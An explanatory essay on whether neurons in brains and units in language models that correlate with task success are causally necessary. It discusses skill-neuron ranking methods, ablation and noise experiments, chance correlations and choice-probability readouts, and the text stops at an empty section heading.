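# Whether neurons that track task success are causally necessary for a skill

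## What it means for a neuron to be necessary for a skill

Neuroscientists record the activity of single neurons while an animal performs a task, and researchers who study artificial neural networks do much the same with the network's units. Both groups find success-tracking neurons, whose activity correlates with correctness, confidence, or loss (a penalty that grows as a model gives less probability to the right answer). Researchers can find these neurons by observation alone, but they need an experiment to determine whether the animal or the model would do worse without them.

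Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Auxiliary Metrics Help Decoding Skill Neurons in the Wild*, gave a language model multiple-choice arithmetic problems and found a unit whose activation correlated with the model's loss across problems. The correlation doesn't show whether the model needs that unit to do arithmetic, and Zhao and colleagues left the causal test to future work.

### Neurons in brains and units in networks

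A neuron in a brain is a cell that receives signals from other cells and sends out brief electrical pulses called action potentials, or spikes. *Sense and the Single Neuron* (Parker and Newsome, 1998), a review of how neural activity relates to perception, treats neurons as the brain's basic units of information processing and spikes as the main signals they exchange. Experimenters often summarise a neuron's activity as a firing rate, the number of spikes per second.

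The artificial counterpart is a unit. In a transformer, the architecture behind most language models, studies of skills often look at the units of the feed-forward layers. The model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a list of numbers for each token, the hidden state h. A feed-forward layer takes one h at a time and computes an update to it. In the design that Zhao and colleagues studied, unit i has two lists of input weights, wᵢ and gᵢ, and its activation is

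aᵢ(h) = (wᵢ · h) × SiLU(gᵢ · h), where SiLU(x) = x / (1 + e⁻ˣ).

Each dot product measures how well h matches a pattern of weights. SiLU is close to zero for very negative inputs and close to x for large positive ones, so the match with gᵢ acts as a gate on the match with wᵢ. The unit also has a fixed list of output weights, vᵢ, and the layer's output is a sum over all its units:

FFN(h) = a₁(h)v₁ + a₂(h)v₂ + … + aₘ(h)vₘ.

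Rai and Yao (2024), in *An Investigation of Neuron Activation as a Unified Lens to Explain Chain-of-Thought*, write out the same kind of sum for a simpler layer, in which each unit has one list of input weights and no gate. In either layer, removing a unit means setting aᵢ to zero. The layer's output then loses the single term aᵢvᵢ, and everything later in the network changes only because that term is missing. Replacing a unit's activation with zero or some other value is called ablation.

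Whether a neuron is necessary for a skill is harder to test in a brain than in an artificial network. *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (Barrett, Morcos and Macke, 2018) points out that researchers can measure every activation and weight in an artificial network and ablate units precisely, while neuroscientists have only partial access to the brains they study.

### What a success signal may be following

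A neuron that fires more on trials that go well may be tracking the stimulus, the choice, the outcome or the difficulty of the trial. In a common mouse experiment, a patch appears on the left or right of a screen, and the mouse turns a small wheel to centre it. A correct turn earns water, and a wrong one brings a burst of white noise. *A prefrontal cortex map based on single-neuron activity* assigns the first 100 milliseconds after the patch appears to the stimulus, the last 100 before the wheel moves to the choice, and the 200 after the water or noise to the outcome. Difficulty could affect activity in all three windows, since a faint patch would be harder to place than a bright one.

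In a well-trained mouse, the signals are strongly correlated. A patch on the left usually leads to a clockwise turn, which leads to water, so a neuron that responds only to left-hand patches will also predict clockwise turns. Researchers can distinguish stimulus signals from choice signals when the mouse turns the wheel the wrong way, because a stimulus signal still follows the patch while a choice signal follows the wheel. Outcome and difficulty are harder to separate because most errors happen on hard trials, so researchers have to compare correct and incorrect trials of equal difficulty.

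For a language model, the stimulus is the text of the problem, the choice is the answer the model favours, and difficulty might depend on the number of digits. Outcome is different because the model gets no reward, such as the water given to an animal, while it is computing its answer. A unit can therefore correlate with correctness only through something in the problem or in the model's own processing. The arithmetic unit, for instance, tracked whether the last digit alone was enough to pick the right answer to a multiplication problem.

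Such correlations are also very common. *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour* reports recordings from 621,733 neurons across 279 brain areas in mice doing a decision task that involved turning a small wheel. Activity correlated with the coming movement almost everywhere, and responses to reward were widespread. If such a correlation were enough to make a neuron necessary, turning the wheel would require nearly the whole brain.

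### Selectivity, necessity, sufficiency and contribution

Selectivity is how strongly a neuron's recorded activity differs between conditions, such as different stimuli, choices or outcomes. Parker and Newsome warned that selectivity does not by itself establish a role in perception. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) raises a similar concern about artificial networks, where measures of selectivity can encourage researchers to assume that a single unit is responsible for a distinct part of a task.

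Necessity is about what happens when the neurons are gone. Let P be the performance of the intact system on a task, and let P₋N be its performance after an experimenter removes a set of neurons N and leaves the rest of the system as it was. Then N is necessary for the skill, at threshold δ, if

P − P₋N ≥ δ.

Whether units count as necessary depends on the threshold δ, the drop in accuracy that their removal must cause. Suppose a model solves 90 problems out of 100, and 87 after it loses some units. Those units are necessary if δ is two points and unnecessary if δ is ten. Many readers will take "necessary" to mean that the model can only guess without the units, which is a much stronger claim. The drop also has to be larger than the ordinary variation between test runs.

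Sufficiency means that activating these neurons, or keeping only them, produces the behaviour. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) examines cases where language models fail a problem in one format, such as symbols, words or code. Transferring the activations of a shared set of neurons across formats corrected most of the wrong answers, while transferring those of the same number of randomly chosen neurons corrected almost none. But the rest of the model was still there to process the transferred activations. Grace Lindsay argues in The Transmitter's *Claims of necessity and sufficiency are not well suited for the study of complex systems* that sufficiency always depends on conditions the experimenter may not fully know. For example, a brainstem structure that is "sufficient" for a mouse's cries still needs lungs and vocal cords.

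Neurons can be sufficient for a function without being necessary for it. *From Engrams to Pathologies of the Brain* discusses the dentate gyrus, a part of the hippocampus. Several studies had argued that mice can retrieve memories without it, but activating it can be enough to trigger retrieval. The paper concludes that a region found dispensable in one experiment has been shown to be dispensable only under that experiment's conditions.

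A neuron can contribute to a behaviour even if removing that neuron alone leaves the behaviour unchanged. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) examines how a language model solves "226-68=". Several units respond to different patterns in the problem, and each contributes by slightly raising the model's score for the answer 158. If one is removed, the others may still be enough to give 158 the highest score, in which case the model's measured accuracy won't change.

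Neuroscientists have long argued over the terms "necessary" and "sufficient". *The command neuron concept* proposed defining a command neuron as one that is both necessary and sufficient to initiate a given behaviour, and the phrase spread. Yoshihara and Yoshihara (2018), in *"Necessary and sufficient" in biology is not necessarily necessary*, objected that biologists were misusing a term from formal logic. In logic, the phrase marks an equivalence, such as the one between being a square and being a polygon with four equal sides and four equal angles. No experiment on neurons supports a claim like that, and the Yoshiharas preferred "indispensable" and "inducing". Anderson and Sternberg (2019), in *A myopic view of "necessity and sufficiency"*, replied that biologists use the words as shorthand for the results of two experiments, one that removes something and one that adds it. The reply seems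 right about the choice of words, because "indispensable" needs a threshold and a list of conditions just as much as "necessary" does.

The Yoshiharas' other worry is harder to dismiss. An animal that loses the neurons controlling its legs may stop fighting, but nobody would conclude that those neurons control aggression. *A call for more clarity around causality in neuroscience*, by Barack, Miller and colleagues, distinguishes between what a behaviour depends on and what produces it. When an animal has learned to fear a sound, its fearful behaviour depends on both the ear and the amygdala, a region central to fear memories, but many neuroscientists would say that only the amygdala produces the fear. Removal tests only for dependence, so it would not separate the ear from the amygdala. People who call a neuron necessary for a skill usually mean something closer to saying that it produces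 the skill. To support that claim, they also need to know what else removing the neuron impairs, since deafness, for example, impairs every behaviour that relies on hearing.

### Three qualifications

In *Causal circuit explanations of behavior*, Gomez-Marin writes that a circuit's activity is necessary for a behaviour if the behaviour would not have occurred without that activity. He adds that necessity in biology nearly always depends on circumstances. Three circumstances matter most for claims about skills.

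Neurons can be necessary individually or jointly. If two units carry the same signal, removing either one may do nothing while removing both ruins performance, so the pair is necessary even though neither unit is necessary alone. Anderson and Sternberg discuss a pair of cells that controls feeding in fruit flies, where activating one cell might be enough to start a meal but preventing it might require silencing both. The ambiguity grows with larger populations, because the cells that trigger a behaviour when stimulated may not be the ones whose loss abolishes it. Leavitt and Morcos raise the possibility that the relevant signal in artificial networks is a weighted combination of many units. Ablating units one at a time is a poor way to detect such a signal.

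A neuron may also be necessary for learning a skill, for performing it, or for both. Ablating a unit in a trained network shows how the network performs without a unit it had throughout training. As Leavitt and Morcos point out, this cannot show whether the network had to develop such a unit. Testing that requires changing the training, for example by penalising selectivity while the network learns, and seeing whether the skill still appears. Lesions in animals are harder to interpret because animals keep learning after the damage. Anderson and Sternberg note that recovery from a surgical lesion takes days or weeks, long enough for other circuits to compensate, and that rapid, reversible silencing sometimes causes a deficit where a lesion of the same structure does not.

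The neurons necessary for a skill may differ from one animal to another. DeAngelis and Newsome (2004), in *Perceptual "Read-Out" of Conjoined Direction and Disparity Maps in Extrastriate Area MT*, passed small electrical currents through 102 sites in area MT, a region of the visual cortex that processes motion, while three monkeys judged which way a field of dots was moving. They chose sites where the neurons were strongly selective for direction. In two monkeys, the current biased judgments at sites with weak tuning for depth and had little or no effect at sites with strong depth tuning. In the third monkey, it often biased judgments at both kinds of site. They favour the explanation that the animals had settled on different readouts, meaning the weights with which later stages combine neurons' activities into a decision. The experiment stimulated neurons rather than removing them, so it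 does not measure necessity. Still, it suggests that it is risky to generalize about which neurons monkeys need from evidence in one or two animals.

Barrett and colleagues describe work on networks that learned the same task from different random starting points. The networks' units covered overlapping sets of signals, but individual units differed. A unit that is necessary in one network may therefore have no counterpart in another. *Neuroscience needs behavior* (2017) makes a similar point about brains, where different circuits can produce the same behaviour.

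A usable claim therefore has to specify the units, the threshold, the trained model and the task. An experiment can refute the claim that "these 50 units are jointly necessary, at a threshold of five percentage points, for this trained model to perform two-digit multiplication", whereas "these are the model's multiplication neurons" is too vague to refute.

### Parker and Newsome's criteria

Removal is one line of evidence among several. Parker and Newsome listed seven conditions that a set of neurons should ideally meet before anyone claims that it plays a critical role in a perceptual event:

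1. Researchers measure and analyse the neurons' responses and the subject's responses in comparable ways.
2. The neurons carry relevant information while the subject is doing the task.
3. Their signals are reliable enough to account for how precise the subject's judgments are.
4. When the stimulus stays the same, fluctuations in their firing predict the subject's judgment on each trial.
5. Interfering with their firing, for instance by electrical stimulation, changes what the subject reports.
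6. Their firing does not depend on the movement the subject uses to respond.
7. Removing some or all of them, temporarily or permanently, causes a measurable deficit, "however slight or transient in nature".

Parker and Newsome wrote their conditions for perception, but they also apply to other skills, except that the one about movement would make little sense for a motor skill. They intended confidence to grow as a set of neurons meets more of the conditions. Only stimulation and removal require the experimenter to intervene, and researchers can check the rest from recordings and behaviour. That is how neurons in the monkey's lateral intraparietal area became candidates for a role in decisions before anyone had silenced them.

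The removal condition is lenient because δ is barely above zero and the deficit can be temporary. A brief drop in performance on the first day counts, even if the animal has fully recovered by the second. An experimenter who begins testing a week after surgery could miss this deficit.

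## How a neuron gets labelled as a skill neuron from its activations

Wang, Wen and colleagues (2022) introduced the term "skill neuron" in *Finding Skill Neurons in Pre-trained Transformer-based Language Models*. They searched RoBERTa, a language model trained to fill in hidden words, for units whose activations predict the right answer to a classification task. They ranked the units by their activations because they judged that the direct method, disturbing each unit in turn and measuring the damage, would take too much computation. They then ran a causal test on the ranking.

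### Scoring a unit by how well it predicts the label

Wang and colleagues first used prompt tuning to get RoBERTa to do each task. A soft prompt is a list of extra vectors placed in front of the text as if they were words. Training adjusts only these vectors, not the model's own weights, until the model fills a blank with the right label word, such as "Positive" or "Negative" for a film review.

Wang and colleagues then recorded every feed-forward unit's activation at each of the 127 soft-prompt positions. Every text has these same positions, however long it is, and the model's attention layers carry information about the text to them. Earlier methods had used a unit's average or maximum activation over the words of the text, but Wang and colleagues found hardly any highly predictive units with those methods.

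Let a(u, p, x) be the activation of unit u at prompt position p when the model reads text x. For a task with two labels, 0 and 1, the scoring goes as follows:

1. Take the unit's mean activation over the training texts as its threshold, b(u, p).
2. On separate validation texts, treat a(u, p, x) > b(u, p) as a prediction of label 1 and anything else as a prediction of label 0. Acc(u, p) is the share of these predictions that are right.
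3. Give equal credit to a unit that is reliably wrong, since its activation is just as informative: Pred(u, p) = max(Acc(u, p), 1 − Acc(u, p)).
4. Keep the best position in the prompt. Repeat with five separately trained prompts, P₁ to P₅, and average the results: Pred(u) = (1/5) Σₜ max Pred(u, p), where each maximum runs over the positions p in Pₜ.

Suppose a unit's mean activation at one prompt position is 0.30, which serves as the threshold, and the validation set has five positive and five negative reviews. The activations are 0.10, 0.15, 0.22, 0.28 and 0.41 on the positive reviews, and 0.27, 0.35, 0.38, 0.44 and 0.52 on the negative ones. Only one positive review is above the threshold and only one negative review is below it, so Acc is 2/10 and Pred is 0.8. If no other position has a higher Pred, the unit scores 0.8 for this prompt. With scores of 0.9, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.8 for the other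 four prompts, its predictivity is 0.80.

The units with the highest predictivity are the task's skill neurons. The method has no minimum score, so it labels some units as skill neurons even when none predicts the task well. For tasks with three labels, Wang and colleagues split the task into two-way decisions, found the best unit for each, and trained a small classifier on the activations of those units.

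Wang and colleagues applied the method to seven tasks. Three involve classifying the sentiment of single sentences from film reviews (SST-2), whole reviews (IMDB) and tweets (TweetEval). The two inference tasks are to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither (MNLI), and whether a passage contains the answer to a question (QNLI). The last two involve classifying topics, which the researchers reduced to two labels each: business or sport for AG News, and company or athlete for DBpedia. The table gives accuracies in per cent. "Top units" means the single best unit, or the best pair for TweetEval and MNLI.

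| Task | Whole model, tuned prompt | Top units, tuned prompt | Top units, random prompt | Top units, untrained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 91.8 | 91.6 | 78.1 | 52.8 |
| IMDB | 91.6 | 92.0 | 76.7 | 58.0 |
| TweetEval | 70.0 | 56.0 | 48.2 | 48.3 |
| MNLI | 76.8 | 74.7 | 39.8 | 32.2 |
| QNLI | 85.7 | 86.0 | 69.5 | 54.3 |
| AG News | 98.8 | 98.9 | 96.0 | 62.7 |
| DBpedia | 99.7 | 99.8 | 98.8 | 60.9 |

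On most tasks except TweetEval, one or two units predict the label about as well as the whole model does. On TweetEval, the untrained model scored exactly 48.3 in all five trials, which suggests that the classifier was giving every tweet the same answer. A score of 56.0 is modest against that baseline.

The last two columns show that prompts made of random vectors still reveal predictive units in the trained model, while a model with random weights has much weaker ones. Wang and colleagues concluded that the units most likely acquire their selectivity during pretraining, before any prompt tuning. That seems right for the topic tasks, where random prompts do almost as well as tuned ones. But for MNLI, tuning the prompt raises the score from 39.8 to 74.7, so the label "skill neuron" depends heavily on the trained prompt.

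Wang and colleagues also checked whether the units were merely responding to particular words. The words most associated with the top SST-2 unit did not convey sentiment. When they replaced the label words with random ones, the unit rankings stayed similar (average rank correlation 0.87).

### Adding noise to the top-ranked units

Wang and colleagues tested whether RoBERTa relies on these units by adding random noise (mean 0, standard deviation 0.1) to the activations of more and more units, starting with the most predictive. As a control, they added noise to units in random order. Accuracy on TweetEval fell much further when they started with the most predictive units, and the other six tasks showed the same pattern. Wang and colleagues called the units "crucial" but did not specify how large a drop in accuracy was needed to justify that label.

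Wang and colleagues then disturbed units in the order ranked for a different task. Accuracy on tweets fell more with rankings from the two film-review tasks than with rankings from inference or topic tasks. To compare all the pairs of tasks, they measured the area between the accuracy curves for the borrowed ranking and for a random order. Rankings from tasks of the same type generally did more damage. This is evidence of specificity, because if the units mattered equally for every task, disturbing them would do similar damage whichever task had supplied the ranking. But the areas were standardised within each task, so the comparison shows which rankings did the most damage, not how many points of accuracy were lost.

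Noise in the units found with soft prompts also hurt two other adapted versions of RoBERTa more than noise in random units did. One version was adapted by adding small trainable layers and the other by adjusting only the bias terms. Both methods leave the units' main weights unchanged.

Noise is not removal, however. Adding noise εᵢ to the activation of each disturbed unit i changes the layer's output to

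FFN(h) + Σ εᵢvᵢ,

where the sum runs over the disturbed units and vᵢ is the unit's list of output weights. Every original term aᵢvᵢ is still there. Accuracy might fall because the noise drowns out what the units were signalling, or because the added random vector disrupts later layers. The second could happen even with a unit whose activation is the same for every text and therefore carries no information about the task. Disturbing random units controls for this only if they have similar output weights and sit in similar layers.

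Noise can also fail to hide a useful signal, because the same amount of noise removes more information from some units than from others. If a unit's activation is 0.9 for positive reviews and 0.1 for negative ones, noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 would almost never push it across the midpoint, so later layers could still use the signal. If the two values were 0.52 and 0.48, the same noise would nearly erase the difference.

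The experiment shows that disturbing the top-ranked units affects RoBERTa's answers more than disturbing random ones. This meets Parker and Newsome's criterion about interfering with neurons' activity, but leaves open whether their criterion about removing the neurons is met.

Ackermann and Ohmer (2023), in *On the Relationship between Skill Neurons and Robustness in Prompt Tuning*, came closer to testing removal. They repeated the procedure on RoBERTa and T5. Because T5's activations are much larger, the same noise would have affected the two models differently, so they set activations to zero instead. Zeroing between 1% and 15% of the units, starting with the most predictive, reduced accuracy much more than zeroing the same number of random units. Zeroing also has problems, since zero may be an unusual value for a unit, but the basic finding does not depend on noise.

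The finding concerns large groups, though. RoBERTa's base version has 12 layers of 3,072 feed-forward units, so 1% is about 370 units and 15% is more than 5,500. The finding is evidence that many units are jointly necessary, but only weak evidence about the single unit that scored 92.0 on IMDB. The control was also weaker in T5, as Ackermann and Ohmer acknowledged. Many of T5's units are inactive at any moment, so many of the randomly chosen ones would have been at zero anyway.

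To make the model smaller, Wang and colleagues also tried the reverse experiment, keeping only the 2% of units with the highest predictivity in the top nine layers and fixing the rest at their mean activations. Accuracy fell from 91.8 to 89.3 on SST-2, from 91.6 to 87.6 on IMDB and from 76.8 to 70.0 on MNLI. The attention layers and the three lowest feed-forward layers were still intact, so these results don't show that the kept units are sufficient on their own. Wang and colleagues also report no matching run with a random 2% of units, so it is hard to know how much of the result is due to choosing skill neurons.

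### Other ways of ranking the same units

The choice of score affects which units get the label. Wang and colleagues re-ranked RoBERTa's units with a selectivity index from earlier work on image networks. Disturbing the top-ranked units had no more effect than disturbing random ones. So the finding that predictive units matter more holds for their predictivity score but does not extend to selectivity in general.

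Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, compared three ways of ranking neurons, the individual numbers in a language model's hidden states, for grammatical properties such as tense and gender. Two rankings came from trained classifiers. The third ordered neurons by how much their average values differed between groups of words, such as past-tense and present-tense words. The third ranking's top neurons were not the best for recovering the property with a classifier, but changing them affected the language model's own predictions more than changing the top neurons from either of the other rankings.

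A newer variant scores units by information gain. *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?* (2026) sorts each unit's activations into eight bins and calculates how much knowing the bin reduces uncertainty about the label:

IG(u) = H(Y) − Σ P(b) H(Y | b),

where H is entropy, Y is the label and the sum runs over the bins b. Using bins means that a unit can score well even if its activation is high for one label at both extremes, which a single threshold would miss. The calculation uses only activations and labels. It never involves the model's output, so the ranking can disagree with one based on ablation, and the paper compares the two for that reason.

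Low-ranked units can also carry information about the correct answer. Zhao, Jiang and Yoshinaga (2024), in *Neuron Empirical Gradient*, ranked the 352,256 feed-forward units of the language model Llama2-7B by estimating how changes in each unit's activation would affect the probabilities of the possible answers. They then predicted answers from successive groups of 64 units. Accuracy declined only gradually down the ranking, and even the lowest-ranked groups did better than guessing. On these tasks, the boundary between skill neurons and other units depends largely on the cutoff the researcher chooses.

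### Correlating units with the model's loss

The activations of Wang and colleagues' skill neurons predict the correct label, which is a property of the text, so a neuron could predict it perfectly even on problems that the model gets wrong. Zhao and colleagues extended the method to also find neurons that track success. Their procedure replaces the label with any number m(x) attached to a problem x, such as the model's loss on x.

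They used a version of Qwen 1.5 with 1.8 billion parameters and trained 20 soft-prompt vectors for each task. The prompt comes after the question, because Qwen processes text from left to right and each position can draw only on earlier ones. For each unit and prompt position, they computed the Pearson correlation between activation and score over the validation problems:

r(u, p) = Σ (a(u, p, x) − ā)(m(x) − m̄) / √[Σ (a(u, p, x) − ā)² × Σ (m(x) − m̄)²],

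where ā and m̄ are the means and each sum runs over the problems x. A unit's score is its highest correlation at any prompt position. Zhao and colleagues ranked the units by the absolute value of that score and then read the problems on which a top unit was most or least active. If m(x) is 1 for one label and 0 for the other, the method picks out units that predict the label, so they describe it as a generalisation of Wang and colleagues' procedure.

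In the first of their three experiments, Zhao and colleagues used question-and-answer pairs that GPT-4 had written to call for either spatial reasoning or metaphor. They scored spatial reasoning as 1 and metaphor as 0, and ten units had correlations of at least 0.83 with this score. These correlations show only that the units distinguish two kinds of text. In the example the paper prints, a ball is to the right of a box and the box is on a table, and the answer given is that the ball is to the right of the table. That doesn't follow, but the pair still counts as spatial reasoning. A unit could reach a high correlation by responding to words for places and objects.

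The second experiment used HANS, a set of inference problems designed to expose shortcuts. One shortcut is lexical overlap, the assumption that a sentence follows from another because it uses the same words. For example, "The judge advised the lawyer" does not follow from "The judge was advised by the lawyer". The score recorded whether a problem was built around lexical overlap or another shortcut. The cut-off for the top ten was lower here, at 0.43. The score grouped the other two shortcuts together, but the top unit's activations differed between them. Again, the score describes the problem and not the model's answer, so a model that never used the shortcut could still have units that respond to it.

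Only the third experiment, on arithmetic, measured success, using the model's loss. Its multiple-choice problems came from BigBench, a large collection of tests for language models. The activations of the top ten units had correlations of at least 0.93 with the loss, so a straight-line fit to any one unit's activations accounts for at least about 86% of the variation in loss.

Zhao and colleagues looked at the ten problems on which the selected unit had its lowest activations. All ten were multiplications in which the last digit was enough to identify the answer. One asked for 56510 × 52373. Since 0 × 3 = 0, the product must end in 0, so a solver can rule out choices such as 16619555 without doing the multiplication. They then plotted the unit's activations for problems with and without this shortcut, and the two groups were clearly separate. The method had selected this unit without being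 told to look for last digits.

The unit's function is less clear. In Qwen's gated design, activations can be negative, so the "lowest" activation might be a large negative value rather than one near zero. The problems that contain the shortcut might also differ from the others in operation, number length or answer choices, so the unit could be responding to one of those differences. Even if it does detect the shortcut, it may not help the model use it. The paper's abstract refers to neurons that "drive known skills", but its limitations section describes the findings as correlational.

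### How large a correlation chance can produce

Both methods pick the best score out of millions, and some of those scores will be high by chance. The statistical theory paper *Are Discoveries Spurious?* (2015) recommends comparing a discovery with the largest correlation that would turn up among the same number of unrelated variables.

We can do this calculation roughly for Zhao and colleagues' search, which used Qwen 1.5. Its predecessor, Qwen-1.8B, has 24 layers, according to documentation from PaddleNLP, a software library. The predecessor's feed-forward layers are 5,504 units wide, according to a user post by hafezmg48, *Intermediate_size is doubled in config.json*. If Qwen 1.5 has the same shape, the search covered about 2.64 million combinations of unit and prompt position (24 × 5,504 × 20).

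Suppose that none of these has any real relationship to the loss. The largest correlation to expect is roughly the value r* that one candidate in 2.64 million would exceed by chance, in either direction:

2,640,000 × Pr(|r| ≥ r*) = 1.

For normally distributed data, that is about 5.1 standard deviations from zero. A chance correlation across n problems has a standard deviation of about 1/√n, so r* is close to 5.1/√n when n is large. The table uses the exact distribution, which matters when n is small.

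| Validation problems | Largest correlation expected by chance |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.88 |
| 50 | 0.65 |
| 100 | 0.48 |
| 200 | 0.35 |
| 500 | 0.22 |
| 1,000 | 0.16 |

Zhao and colleagues do not state the size of their validation sets. Chance could explain the correlation of 0.93 only if the arithmetic set had about 15 problems or fewer, which is hard to believe. It could explain the 0.83 from the first experiment only if that set had about 25 or fewer. The 0.43 from HANS is the least secure, since chance could produce it with about 130 problems.

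These figures are approximate. Many units have similar activations, so there are effectively fewer candidates and the largest chance correlation is lower. Near-duplicate problems raise it, because they add less information than the same number of distinct problems. A few extreme activations could also produce larger correlations than expected under a normal distribution. Zhao and colleagues could avoid these assumptions by shuffling the losses among the problems, repeating the whole search and recording the largest correlation each time. Testing the chosen units on new problems would also help, because units picked from a large search usually look better on the data used to select them.

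Wang and colleagues' main results are unlikely to be due to luck. Their search covered about 4.7 million combinations for each trained prompt, but the validation sets were large. With IMDB's 5,000 validation reviews, the best combination would predict the label about 54% of the time by chance alone, compared with the 92.0% they found. Even the untrained model exceeded that chance level, at 58.0%, presumably because random weights still pass on some information about the words in a review.

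### The missing ablation

No later study appears to have ablated the arithmetic unit. A simple experiment would be to replace the unit's activation and compare how much accuracy falls on multiplications where the last digit determines the answer and on those where it doesn't. If the shortcut depends on the unit, accuracy should fall mainly on the first group.

The closest published test concerns factual questions. In *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) asked the language model Gemma 3 4B each question ten times and kept only the questions it got right every time or wrong every time. They then trained a classifier on the contributions of 348,160 units to distinguish the two groups, with a penalty that drives most of the classifier's weights to zero. On the TriviaQA question set, nine units had nonzero weights.

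When Cavus and colleagues set those nine units to zero, accuracy on held-out questions fell from 49.6% to 47.2%. Zeroing random units from the same layers lowered it to 48.2%, so choosing units that tracked success accounted for only about one percentage point of the drop. The significance test compared the damaged model with the intact one, so it does not show whether the difference between the chosen and random units is significant. They also did not check whether the model got worse at other tasks.

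The selection was unstable when Cavus and colleagues repeated it on resampled training data for TriviaQA and two other question sets. On average, two runs shared 45% to 69% of the units that either selected. Of the 22 units chosen across the three sets, 19 had a correlation above 0.7, positive or negative, with some unit that the classifier had left out. When several units carry nearly the same signal, this kind of classifier tends to keep one more or less arbitrarily and drop the rest. Zeroing the nine chosen units leaves the correlated units intact, so the small drop in accuracy may understate how much the model relies on the signal they share.

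## Why a neuron can predict success without contributing to it

When several neurons carry nearly the same signal, they can all track success even if the decision depends on only one of them. Neuroscientists have studied this problem mostly in tasks with two possible answers, where they measure how well a neuron's activity predicts the animal's choice.

### Choice probability and choice correlation

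Suppose a monkey watches the same ambiguous pattern of moving dots on many trials and answers "left" on some and "right" on others. The stimulus never changes, so it can't explain why the answers differ. If a neuron fires more before one of the answers, its activity must be related to the choice through something other than the stimulus.

Chicharro, Panzeri and Haefner (2021), in *Stimulus-dependent relationships between behavioral choice and sensory neural responses*, define choice probability as the probability that a neuron's spike count is higher on a random trial with one choice than on a random trial with the other. By convention, the first choice is the one that matches the neuron's preferred stimulus. For example, a neuron that prefers rightward motion might fire 9, 12 and 15 spikes on three "right" trials, and 8, 10 and 11 on three "left" trials. The "right" count is higher in seven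 of the nine possible pairs, so the choice probability is 7/9, or about 0.78, compared with a chance level of 0.5.

Choice correlation is a related measure that is easier to handle mathematically. It assumes that the brain forms an estimate ŝ of the stimulus and answers "right" whenever ŝ is above some threshold. A neuron's choice correlation is the correlation between its response and ŝ across trials with the same stimulus. Experimenters can't observe ŝ, so they usually compute choice probability from the animal's answers and convert it. When both answers are equally common and the relationship is weak, the conversion is

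CP ≈ 1/2 + (√2/π) × C,

where CP is the choice probability and C the choice correlation. A choice correlation of 0.1 corresponds to a choice probability of about 0.545. Chicharro and colleagues show that this relationship holds whether the neuron influences the decision or the decision influences the neuron, so neither measure can reveal the direction of cause.

Lakshminarasimhan, Pouget and colleagues (2018), in *Inferring decoding strategies for multiple correlated neural populations*, derive choice correlation for a linear readout, in which the estimate is a weighted sum of the neurons' responses: ŝ = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + w_N r_N, apart from a constant. The noise covariance matrix Σ describes how the responses vary from trial to trial when the stimulus stays the same. Its entry Σ_kj is the covariance between neurons k and j, and its diagonal entry Σ_kk is neuron k's own variance, σ_k². The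 derivation has three steps:

1. The covariance between neuron k and the estimate is w₁Σ_k1 + w₂Σ_k2 + … + w_NΣ_kN, which is the k-th entry of the vector Σw.
2. The variance of the estimate is wᵀΣw.
3. A correlation is a covariance divided by the two standard deviations, so

C_k = (Σw)_k / √(σ_k² wᵀΣw).

Neuron k's weight, w_k, appears in only one term of the sum in step 1. The other terms come from neurons whose noise is correlated with neuron k's. Those terms can make the sum large even when w_k is zero, or cancel neuron k's term so that the sum is zero even when w_k is large.

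### An example with two neurons

In a hypothetical pair of neurons, each neuron's response has a variance of 1, and the noise correlation between them is 0.8. The stimulus the animal sees affects the average response of neuron 1 but not that of neuron 2.

If the readout uses neuron 1 alone, then w = (1, 0), Σw = (1, 0.8) and wᵀΣw = 1, so neuron 2 has a choice correlation of 0.8. The readout does not use neuron 2, so removing it does not change the decision.

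Now let w = (1, −0.8), so that the readout subtracts 0.8 times neuron 2's response. The first entry of Σw is 1 − 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.36. The second is 0.8 − 0.8 = 0, so neuron 2 has a choice correlation of zero. The variance of the estimate, wᵀΣw, is 0.36, and its standard deviation, the decision noise, is 0.6. If an experimenter holds neuron 2's activity at its average, the readout can no longer subtract the shared noise, and the decision noise rises to 1.0.

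| | w = (1, 0) | w = (1, −0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| Choice correlation of neuron 1 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Choice correlation of neuron 2 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Decision noise with both neurons | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Decision noise without neuron 2 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Suppose that a rightward stimulus raises neuron 1's average response by 1, a leftward one lowers it by 1, and the answer depends on the sign of the estimate. With w = (1, −0.8) and normally distributed noise, accuracy is about 95%. Without neuron 2, it falls to about 84%. Neuron 2 is therefore necessary if the threshold is a ten-percentage-point drop in accuracy, although it isn't selective for the stimulus and doesn't correlate with the choice.

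Neuron 2 works like a second microphone that picks up only background noise, which an engineer can subtract from the main recording. The weights (1, −0.8) are the best possible for these two neurons. After the readout subtracts all the noise that neuron 2 can account for, the remainder is uncorrelated with neuron 2.

The same thing can happen in large populations. Gu, Angelaki and DeAngelis (2014), in *Contribution of correlated noise and selective decoding to choice probability measurements*, simulated 1,000 neurons that responded to heading, the direction in which an animal is moving. The simulated decision used only 500 of them. The other 500 still had choice probabilities different from 0.5, as long as their noise was correlated with that of the neurons in use.

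In another version of the simulation, the two groups shared no noise, and neurons in the second group predicted choices only if they had some weight in the decision. Gu and colleagues compared both versions with recordings from monkeys. Some real neurons prefer one heading when the monkey sees motion and the opposite heading when it feels motion. They have choice probabilities below 0.5 when the monkey relies on vision and above 0.5 when it relies on its sense of balance. Both versions could reproduce this pattern, but the one in which these neurons contributed to the decision better matched other features of the neural and behavioural data. So choice probabilities can provide information about the readout, but only under assumptions about which neurons share noise.

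If researchers knew Σ, they could calculate the weights from the choice correlations, up to an overall scale. In the two-neuron example, choice correlations of 1.0 and 0.8 are only possible with w = (1, 0). But 1,000 neurons have 499,500 pairwise correlations to estimate, and small errors in those estimates can greatly change the inferred weights. *A micro-pool model for decision-related signals in visual cortical areas* describes a single neuron's decision-related firing as circumstantial evidence that the neuron might be involved.

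### Feedback from the decision

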